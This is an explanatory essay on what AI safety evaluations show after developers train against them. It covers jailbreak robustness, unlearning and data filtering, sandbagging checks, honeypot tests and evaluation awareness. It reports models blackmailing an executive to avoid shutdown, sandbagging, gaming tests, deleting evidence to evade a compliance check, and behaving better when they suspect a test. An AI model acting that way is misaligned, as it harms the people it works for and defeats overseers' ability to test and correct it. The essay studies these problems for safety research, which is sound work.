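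A test that counts only successful hijackings can't detect misreporting. An agent that ignores a hidden instruction passes whether it tells the user about the instruction or misreports what it read, so training to pass the test doesn't favour honesty. Silence may be acceptable when the injection is trivial, and Anthropic notes that users won't always want to hear about every attempt. But a developer who trains a model to distrust what it reads should also check that it still reports accurately on material that looks suspicious but matters to the user.

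### What a developer may claim

After adversarial training, a developer can make several claims of increasing breadth, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The system resists the attacks in this set | A retest on the set, with the refusal rate for harmless requests |
| It resists new versions of those attacks | Tests on modified versions left out of training |
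| It resists some other kinds of attack | Tests on whole families left out of training |
| It withstood skilled attackers for a stated time | A fresh attempt to break the current version, with details of who attacked, what they knew and what counted as success |

A developer can check whether a safeguard resists a list of attacks by trying each one, but passing doesn't show that it resists everything an attacker might try, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Attackers also choose their methods, and will use one that works even if it makes up a tiny fraction of all possible attacks. A block rate of 95% on a test set therefore doesn't mean that a persistent attacker will fail 95% of the time.

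Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a pass is evidence of a safety property, rather than of having learned to pass, only if robustness extends beyond the particular items in the test. Even then, a feasible number of harmless results provides little evidence about very rare harms. Nasr and colleagues go further, arguing that no empirical test can prove a defence robust. A test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and this is informative only if the testers tried hard to break the defence.

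Before Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built their final classifier system, they tested an intermediate version in a programme that paid people to find weaknesses. Participants sent 569,000 queries and found five serious weaknesses, but nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single attack that gets answers to all the target questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic could accurately have said that participants found no universal jailbreak, but not that the system had none.

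## Judging a lower score on a capability test

Testers use a capability test to learn what a determined person could get from a model, so a refusal spoils the measurement, even though it is the result a developer hopes for on a safeguard test. Such a person might jailbreak the model, fine-tune it (train it further on data they choose), or obtain its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

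Developers use capability test results to decide which protections a model needs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard after judging that the model's abilities fell short of the thresholds for the next level. If a score understates a model's abilities, the developer can release it with too few protections.

In a hypothetical example, a developer must add strong filters and extra security to any model that scores 60% or more on a test of bioweapons knowledge, and its new model can score 70%. If training makes the model refuse a quarter of the questions it would have answered correctly, its score drops to 52.5% and the developer releases it without the extra protections. Anyone who gets past the refusals then has a model that can still score 70%, with fewer protections in the way. Unlike narrow training on a jailbreak test, this training could leave the public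 worse off than no training.

The refusals give some protection, which the developer can count as a safeguard. If the developer also cites the low score as evidence that the model is weak, they are counting the same protection twice.

A low score on a capability test is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a high score. A model that completes a hard task can do it, unless the answer leaked or the test had a shortcut, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have refused, misread the instructions or given up early. The test therefore shows only the least a model can do. Developers can treat the result as an upper limit only if they have good reason to think the model did its best.

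### Four causes of a low score

The table separates four causes of a lower score by how easily someone could restore the ability. Open weights are weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download.

| Cause of the low score | New prompts | Fine-tuning | Release with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Jailbreaks can restore the answers | A few hundred steps or fewer usually restore them | Users can remove the refusals themselves |
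| It underperforms on test items it recognises | Unfamiliar questions can reveal the ability | Retraining on similar items can restore the score | Users whose questions don't resemble the test may have the full ability from the start |
| It has partly unlearned the knowledge | A jailbreak or a new question format sometimes recovers it | Retraining on related facts recovers most of it | Users with some related data can recover much of the rest |
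| It never learned the knowledge | Prompts help only if they contain the missing information | Users have to teach it the missing material | The protection lasts until someone obtains the data and does the training |

The first two causes are suppression, the fourth is absence, and unlearning can turn out to be either.

Refusals are the easiest to identify, because testers can switch safeguards off and compare. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model released in June 2026, includes results on CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of them with safeguards off and none with the default safeguards on. The zero reflects the safeguards, so only the 52.7% estimates capability. Anthropic also sells one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic,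 Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Testers would learn little about what the shared model can do by testing Fable alone.

Refusals that come from the model's own training are harder to switch off cleanly, but they are usually shallow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports the argument that safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" around a model's abilities without removing them. This would explain why a little further training is enough to undo the fine-tuning.

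### Retraining as a test of removal

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning methods, distinguishes methods that change the weights from methods that intervene while the model runs, for example by filtering its reasoning. The second group may suppress the model's outputs without removing the knowledge. Changing the weights may remove the knowledge or only make it harder to reach.

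Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a way to tell the difference. They start from a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has truly removed the answer, the weights should look the same, apart from random variation, whichever year is correct. In symbols,

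I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ stands for the original weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. No one can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an experiment:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that are no help in guessing one another.
2. They apply the unlearning method to all of these facts.
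3. They retrain the model on four fifths of the facts, with the correct answers.
4. They test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining facts contain almost no information about the test facts. If the model answers the test questions correctly after retraining, the answers must have stayed in its weights, and the retraining only got it to use them again.

The researchers ran the experiment mainly on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The questions included ones on the years of twentieth-century events, general academic knowledge, and items from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to be less likely to produce the unwanted text and more likely to produce text it should keep. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity on harmful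 prompts, and the third method trains the model on incorrect answers. The first two clearly lowered accuracy, and the third lowered it less.

Deeb and Roger measured how much came back with a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep by no more than 5%. This rate slightly overstates recovery, because guessing gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right. If the original model scored 80%, for example, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of about 70%, which is 83% of the original advantage over guessing. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still there. In one series of runs with RMU, the researchers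 strengthened the unlearning until accuracy on the material to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

The researchers got a different result when they planted facts themselves, by fine-tuning the model on random birth years for invented people, and then applied unlearning. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so the changes are easy to reverse. A developer who demonstrates an unlearning method on planted facts may therefore overestimate how well it removes what the model learned in its main training, where dangerous knowledge usually comes from.

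The same experiment can expose selective failure, in which a model does badly on particular items but well on similar ones. Training on a test's own questions could cause this, and so could sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately underperforms. To check their method, Deeb and Roger built a model that got only 35% of one set of planted birthdays right and 82% of another, although they had arranged for the first set to remain in the weights. Retraining quickly raised the 35% to 83%. The example was artificial, and they caution that the result may not carry over to knowledge hidden in more natural ways.

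Failure to recover the knowledge is weaker evidence than success. If a model hid each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others, even if all of them were still present. The method also requires knowledge that testers can split into independent pieces, so that they can teach half and see whether the rest comes back. They can't split programming this way, so the check doesn't cover skills such as hacking.

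Deeb and Roger also acknowledge that a model may be safe without having the knowledge removed. If a developer keeps the weights private and controls all fine-tuning, making the knowledge hard to reach might be enough. This is a reasonable argument for releasing a model, but not for recording that the model lacks the knowledge. Because the argument relies on a safeguard, the developer has to show that the safeguard resists attack.

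### Knowledge that a model never learned

Some models score low because they lack the capability being tested. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats filtered out. A keyword filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter version discarded everything it flagged, 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. For the final stage, a milder version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

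The researchers took care that a lower score would mean less knowledge. They found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP's biology questions gets 46% right, against 25% for random guessing. Training that only stopped a model from doing this could cut its score by 21 points without removing any knowledge. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, and also used a version of the test in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and standard tests showed no loss of general knowledge.

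The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text on the filtered topics. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best existing methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a company that customised such a model for a harmless purpose could restore the dangerous knowledge by accident. The same Wikipedia training did not change the filtered models' scores, because they had little hidden knowledge to recover.

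O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology. They had another model rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, then mixed the false versions into the training data. This did not substantially suppress the knowledge, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

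When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage that contained the answer, it could use the passage as well as any other model. Circuit breaking blocked this, so it complements filtering, but no defense the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. Someone who can find the passage can also read it without the model's help, which limits the extra danger. Still, a capability test without search tools may understate what a filtered model can do for a user who has them.

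A rule against ever lowering a capability score would forbid this work, even though the filtered models are less dangerous to release than unfiltered ones. The developer's claim is sound if the score is low because the model lacks the knowledge, and if it stays low when testers try hard to recover that knowledge.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

For a model with open weights, an assessor also has to ask how easily someone could teach it what the developer left out of its training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them to predict how mutations change a protein, and developers often withhold data on viruses from them as a precaution.

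The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They scored each model by how well its ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. Filtering out viral proteins had more effect on the larger models. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the gains were 0.232 and 0.231.

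But fine-tuning on the withheld proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. Fine-tuning the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if suitable training data were available.

O'Brien and colleagues had already accepted that computation would not be the main obstacle, since anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get. The biology text they used in their attack comes from the WMDP project, whose creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The protein study, by contrast, took its virus sequences from a public database. The two studies are therefore compatible. The effect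 of filtering lasts longer when the missing material is scarce, so an estimate for one field is weak evidence about another.

These retraining experiments test something different from Deeb and Roger's. Maiwald and colleagues trained their models on the same material they had withheld, so the recovery shows that the models could learn it with little training, but is not evidence that they already had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger retrained on other facts, so recovery in their experiments does show that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. A report that "fine-tuning restored the capability" is ambiguous without a description of the fine-tuning data.

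The average effect of filtering can also mislead. In the largest protein model, removing viral data lowered the mutation score by an average of 0.124 across 31 viral tests. The score fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the influenza family, so the average is of little use to an assessor worried about influenza.

Filtering training data may become more effective as models grow, and there is some evidence of this for language models too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on filtered data needed 7,000 times as much computation to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical text. That figure applies only to training on filtered data. Someone who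 fine-tunes the finished model on the missing material could reach the same performance with much less computation.

### Leaving out dangerous training

Developers can also leave out training that would build a dangerous skill, without filtering out everything the model might read about it. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Claude Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and that any cybersecurity skill the model has probably comes from general improvements. In four tests with safeguards off, its results were mixed compared with those of the previous Sonnet model.

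| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known vulnerabilities reproduced in one attempt | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: software targets on which the model made any progress | 31.6% | 54.5% |
| Firefox 147: attempts that got at least partway to a working exploit | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| ExploitBench: average number of exploitation steps achieved, out of 16 | 3.07 | 4.18 |

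Anthropic judged Sonnet 5's cyber abilities to be generally stronger than Sonnet 4.6's, but an assessor who saw only the CyberGym results would conclude that Sonnet 5 was less dangerous. To measure the effect of omitting cyber training, a developer would need to compare Sonnet 5 with an otherwise identical model that had received it, because an older model differs in other ways too.

Larger models follow the same pattern. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from Claude Opus 5, as it had from Opus 4.8, and that its cyber performance rose anyway. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities in 79.4% of cases and Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model, in 80%. But Opus 5 turned them into complete working exploits only four times, while Mythos 5 did so 13 times. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes this gap partly to the missing training and partly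 to the model's probable smaller size, and expects neither to hold back cyber skills for long.

One likely reason is that attacking and defending software require much of the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unresolved whether data filtering can limit a dangerous skill so closely tied to a useful one, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless training data. A model that gets better at reading code will probably get better at finding flaws in it, whatever data its developer leaves out of training.

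A developer can leave out dangerous training without gaming the test if it still tests the model at full strength and reports the results, as Anthropic did when the scores rose. But it is misleading for the developer to offer "we never trained it to do that" as proof of low ability instead of testing the model.

A lower score needs closer scrutiny when the developer has actively reduced the skill being tested. ITPro described Claude Opus 4.7 at its launch as a model with reduced cyber capabilities. Training against a skill may suppress it rather than remove it, as can happen when a model is trained to unlearn knowledge, so the developer should measure how much fine-tuning it takes to bring the skill back.

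### Testing without refusals

The standard remedy for refusals is to test a helpful-only model. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots (copies saved at different points in training), several snapshots with normal safety training, and the final release candidate. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so Anthropic used the highest score from any snapshot on each test as its estimate of capability. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to overstate ability a little, which is safer than understating it when the estimate determines how much protection to apply.

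Anthropic then checked whether the model had underperformed for any reason, including sandbagging. It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities, using only the runs on a helpful-only model for tests that had them. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, unhelpfulness, or any sign that the model had considered them. Apart from refusals on one biology test, a researcher read every transcript the grader had flagged for sandbagging or scored as at least moderately concerning, and concluded that the grader had been wrong each time.

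If 1,000 random transcripts contain no case of sandbagging, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%. This estimate assumes that the grader would notice every case, and it applies to the tests as a whole, not to each test. If one test supplied 20 of the transcripts and the model sandbagged on a tenth of that test, there would be about a one in eight chance that the sample contained no example of it. A developer worried about a particular test needs to sample more transcripts from that test.

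The second check compared earlier with later snapshots, since a model that could once do a task and now fails it may be hiding the ability. Anthropic resampled each result 30 times and looked for any test on which an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later one's 70th-percentile score. For example, a test would qualify if the earlier snapshot scored above 60% in about seven out of ten resamples and the later one scored below 55% in about as many. The method ignores small random changes, but it also misses small real declines and can't detect a model that has held back from the start.

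Later snapshots of the model scored lower on two kinds of test. On some tests they refused more often, and Anthropic also had results for these tests from a helpful-only model. The other kind consisted of two tests of AI research skills that rewarded cheating. Scores on these may have fallen because later snapshots cheated less, in which case the lower scores measure the model's honest work more accurately. But the model may still be able to find the cheat, and that ability could also matter for risk.

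Anthropic also suppressed patterns inside the model associated with refusal and with recognising a test, and gave it questions from LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology. The model's performance did not change significantly. This is some evidence against hidden underperformance on those questions, though Anthropic calls the work preliminary and accepts that sufficiently subtle sandbagging would probably escape its main checks. Anthropic thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes stating the intention.

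### Refusals in a helpful-only model

The exception in the transcript check was a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. The two most recent helpful-only snapshots of Opus 4.5 often refused the tasks, even though helpful-only models are meant to answer. Earlier helpful-only snapshots had refused each task less than 10% of the time.

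Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone wanted this result. The refusals appeared during training in models that were meant not to refuse, and anyone looking only at the scores would have thought the models were bad at the task. Anthropic did not consider this a major problem because the earlier snapshots had performed about as well on other tests of dangerous biology, and the decision about the next safety level did not depend on this test. Both reasons are fair, but they would not help a developer whose decision did depend on such a test, or who had kept no earlier snapshots. Testers should therefore measure a helpful-only model's refusal rate before they trust its scores.

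Reading transcripts can also reveal a more innocent explanation for a low score. According to thezvi, Anthropic examined 18 transcripts from Opus 5 that might have shown sandbagging. In 16 of them, the model had found a way to score more points but declined to use it because it considered this gaming the test.

Even a model that never refuses can score below its potential if testers use it badly. Sonnet 5's average on ExploitBench rose from 3.96 steps to 4.18 when Anthropic prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. The effect may be larger on long projects. Anthropic said Opus 5 was weaker than Fable 5 in biology partly because Opus 5 spent time on unproductive checking and misjudged the scope of tasks. thezvi replies that users could correct much of this with better instructions, and that no competent person would let a model sit idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study.

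## Judging training against behavioural tests

Many behavioural tests are honeypots, staged scenes that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In a well-known example that Anthropic published in 2025, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails show that an executive plans to shut the model down and that he is having an affair. The researchers counted how often models threatened to expose the affair, and every leading model they tested sometimes did.

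Training against behavioural tests is harder to judge than training against safeguard or capability tests. Unlike training on a circulating jailbreak, teaching a model to leave this executive alone protects nobody, because the company is fictional. Good behaviour in the scene matters only as a sign of how the model would behave elsewhere.

Training can produce good test results without the safety they are meant to indicate in two ways. The model may learn a narrow rule, such as not blackmailing people who want to shut it down, and still falsify records when that suits its goals. A sufficiently different test can reveal this. Or the model may learn to recognise tests and behave well in those, in which case a different test may not help, because the model may recognise that one too. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with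 OpenAI, describes the same difficulty with scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Training may remove the scheming or teach the model to hide it better, and the bad behaviour disappears from the tests in both cases.

### Training on scenes like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It describes how Anthropic tried to fix the blackmail problem in its own models. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three honeypots that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

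They first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenes very similar to the test, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant never took the unethical option. The rate of unethical behaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers next changed the answers used for training. They told the model generating the answers to think carefully about its role, avoid deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so the new model saw only the resulting answers. The best version of the instructions reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

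The assistant declined to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, but its reasoning differed. In one transcript generated without the extra instructions, the model dwelt on a rival AI system's failings before deciding not to sabotage it. In one generated with the instructions, the model listed its ethical obligations and looked for a legitimate way to object to an unfair decision. Increasing the training data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens lowered the rate again, to about 1%.

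Besides measuring the fall from 22% to 1%, Kutasov and colleagues ran a broader assessment, using automated audits like those of Opus 4.5. The training did not reduce misbehaviour in that assessment, a result that a developer could have missed by reporting only the fall. As far as the assessment could detect, the gain was almost entirely score inflation. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common in general.

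### Training on advice to users

Another set of training data worked much better. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks the assistant for advice. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on what automated defences may do without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a number, explains why the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

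A model trained on three million tokens of advice did as well on the honeypot tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of scenes resembling the honeypots. It also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on the broader assessment.

| Training data | Approximate misbehaviour on the three honeypots |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Scenes like the test, with good behaviour | 15% |
| The same kind of scenes, with ethical reasoning | 3% |
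| The same, expanded to 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the step that improved the questions | 2% |
| Advice to users, without the step that rewrote the answers | 19% |

The last two rows come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The advice data was drafted in several steps. In the final step, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit that part more closely. Without this step, the data barely worked. Leaving out an earlier step, which improved the users' questions, made no clear difference.

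The advice format therefore contributed little by itself. If a developer says its training data looked nothing like the test, an assessor can rule out the crudest form of gaming but learns almost nothing about whether the training improved the model.

The honeypots also influenced this training, even though the advice data did not resemble them. The researchers compared many datasets by their honeypot scores, and the instructions for generating the advice began with a description of the behaviour the researchers were worried about. Choosing data by test score can inflate the score even if the data contains no test items, though probably by much less than training on scenes similar to the test. The result on the broader assessment is therefore better evidence than the honeypot scores that the advice worked.

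### Why the misbehaviour occurred

Kutasov and colleagues think the Claude 4 models misbehaved because of a gap in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, without the email accounts and other software tools that the honeypots include. In unfamiliar scenes, the models seem to have fallen back on what they learned from internet text, including science fiction about rogue AI. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

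If the explanation is right, teaching the model to expect better behaviour from AI characters should help, even if the training material doesn't mention blackmail. The researchers trained models on invented stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents discussing the constitution. In one series of experiments, training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

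Adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to ordinary harmful-request exercises made the model's honeypot results improve faster, even though the model never needed the tools. More varied training data can therefore cover more of the behaviour a test is meant to measure without resembling the test.

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models, and they caution that other companies' models may respond differently. They do not fully understand why some of the methods work, and they do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 0% on the honeypots, but they accept that it might still behave harmfully in scenarios they have not tested.

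### When the same examples teach different lessons

Training on examples of good behaviour may generalise poorly because the examples are consistent with several reasons for the behaviour. For instance, a model that declines to blackmail an executive might be following a principle about coercion, a rule about executives or a habit that applies only to email.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, demonstrated this with a deliberately trivial case. They first trained one copy of a small open model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Although a test about cheese could not have distinguished the two copies, the first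 went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American opinions on politics and economics.

The researchers then applied the method to honeypots. They wrote a specification that explained why a model should accept being replaced, trained two open models on documents about it, and then fine-tuned them on simple conversations. In the test, however, the model handled a company's email and discovered that it might be replaced.

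| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the reasons, then conversations without written-out reasoning | 5% | 7% |

Several researchers worked on both this paper and *Teaching Claude Why*, so the two are not independent. But Li and colleagues used another company's models and still found that teaching reasons improved transfer from chat to tasks with tools. Their specification directly addressed fear of replacement, which is what the honeypots test, so the result is good evidence of transfer to a new setting but weaker evidence of transfer to other kinds of misconduct. With enough training data, the conversations with reasoning also brought Qwen3-32B close to zero on the test, which could then no longer distinguish the methods.

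Some models taught safety rules without reasons reinterpreted those rules to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with a bare list of rules, 12% when the researchers added more detailed sub-rules, and 2% when they explained the values behind the rules.

### Narrow faults and general dispositions

Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible to train directly on a behavioural test when the fault is narrow, such as susceptibility to a specific jailbreak. They object to direct training against agentic misalignment, the broader tendency to take harmful actions in pursuit of a goal, because the honeypots reveal only a few of its symptoms.

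An assessor can usually tell whether training to pass a test reduces risk or games the test by asking whether the harm would occur in the form the test presents. A known jailbreak will turn up word for word in real chats. If a model blackmails a fictional executive, the worry is that it would do other harmful things in other settings, such as hiding a mistake or disabling a monitor.

Anthropic's test of sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when the model shouldn't, falls between these cases. Anthropic took real conversations, submitted as feedback, in which earlier models had encouraged users who seemed disconnected from reality. It removed the old answers and had newer models write their own. Because the conversations are real, Anthropic thinks that improvement on them probably reflects improvement in actual use, though it may be limited to these contexts. Claude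 Haiku 4.5, a small model, did better on this test than Opus 4.5, partly because Anthropic had trained it to push back against users. Haiku 4.5 could also sound harsh, and Opus 4.5 may have scored lower because Anthropic tried to make it gentler.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic trained only two production models on synthetic honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, acted deceptively only twice in about 52,000 runs of the original blackmail, sabotage and framing tests.

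Claude Sonnet 4.5 also commented unusually often that it was probably being tested, a sign of evaluation awareness. Anthropic found a refusal or comment of this kind in about 13% of its automated audits. The UK government's AI Security Institute found unprompted comments in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. In Apollo Research's tests, 58% of Sonnet 4.5's transcripts referred unambiguously to being tested, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo saw no strategic deception but could not rule out that this was partly due to the model's awareness of being tested.

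When the UK institute directly asked Sonnet 4.5 to sort tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models, so these figures don't show that it was better at detecting tests. It may instead have become more likely to consider, without prompting, that it was being tested. This makes training a plausible cause, because training can change what a model habitually considers without giving it any new ability.

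Anthropic suspected its own safety training, which by then covered behaviour broadly similar to some of what the tests measured. Researchers searched transcripts from the later stages of training and found the same kind of comment, mostly in exercises about high-stakes misconduct. In one, the model described its situation as a test of whether it would falsify financial documents to preserve itself. A model that is repeatedly rewarded for good behaviour in such scenes could learn to recognise them and to behave well when it does.

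### Suppressing the awareness

The most direct way to find out whether awareness improves behaviour is to reduce it and run the test again. Researchers can do this with open access to a model's internal activity:

1. They look for a pattern of activity associated with tests or fiction. Some patterns come from a catalogue of concepts the model represents, such as "fake or suspicious content". Others come from comparing its activity on pairs of prompts, for example one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario.
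2. They subtract the pattern from the model's activity while it works through a honeypot.
3. They count how often it now misbehaves and how often it mentions a test.
4. They repeat the experiment with unrelated patterns, in case any disturbance of this kind makes the model behave badly.

Anthropic tried subtracting each of 14 patterns from Sonnet 4.5's activity, using 100 honeypots very similar to those in its training. Normally the model mentioned a test in over 80% of them and never misbehaved. Each subtraction made it mention tests less. Misbehaviour stayed at zero for some patterns, rose to 1–5% for most of the others, and peaked at 8% or 9%. Ten unrelated patterns produced no misbehaviour.

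In one test scenario, the model learned that a compliance check would expose its misconduct and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Normally it refused and promised to be open about the situation. With one pattern subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the evidence without discussing the decision. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, which suggests that awareness of being tested can influence behaviour even when the model does not state it. Discarding the transcripts that mention a test would therefore not fully correct the score.

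Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the same honeypots. Taken at face value, the largest effect would mean that about three quarters of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on them depended on awareness. Most of the patterns imply a much smaller share, and the effect varied widely between tests:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misbehaviour, normal | Misbehaviour, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
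| Honeypots resembling its training | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, so awareness seems to explain only a small part of the improvement there. Sonnet 4.5 also behaved at least as well as Sonnet 4 in every version of the experiment. Anthropic concludes that awareness explains some but not all of the improvement.

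The experiment has weaknesses. A pattern labelled as "fake content" might also carry information about ethical behaviour, so subtracting it could affect both. The disturbance may simply have made the model reason worse. The control used unrelated patterns matched in strength to those from the concept catalogue. It is less convincing for the patterns from paired prompts, which varied in strength.

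The results also don't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Recognising a test may simply remind it of its principles. When Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being tested in longer audits, the model mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions and showed no sign of pursuing a secret goal. But a model that needs such a reminder may behave worse in ordinary work, where few situations look like ethics tests, so its score can be misleading even if it isn't trying to deceive.

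### Claude Opus 4.5 and the question of cause

Anthropic changed its approach for Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later. It removed the honeypots and other training material that it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness, and trained the model on difficult requests from users. It added no training to discourage the model from mentioning tests.

An early snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose to a similar level by the end of training. Anthropic suspects that the new training material, which taught the model to think about why a user might be asking something, contributed to the rise. One possible reason is that the user is testing the model. Teaching a model to reason about people's motives may therefore encourage it to suspect a test, even if it has never seen a honeypot.

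Anthropic judges, however, that the awareness influenced Opus 4.5 noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5, but warns that the two sets of experiments used somewhat different patterns and tests. When Anthropic suppressed the awareness in Opus 4.5, the model's behaviour did not change on the sabotage and framing tests, and blackmail increased slightly with some patterns. In the broader audits, misbehaviour rose modestly, but suppressing random patterns also raised it, though by less.

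The comparison shows that leaving honeypots out of training is not enough to prevent evaluation awareness. Training on honeypots may still affect awareness, because the two models may have reached similar levels for different reasons. The weaker influence in Opus 4.5 is consistent with honeypot training teaching a model to behave well when it recognises a test. But Opus 4.5 is also a larger model, and Anthropic removed several kinds of training material at once, so removing the honeypots may not be the cause.

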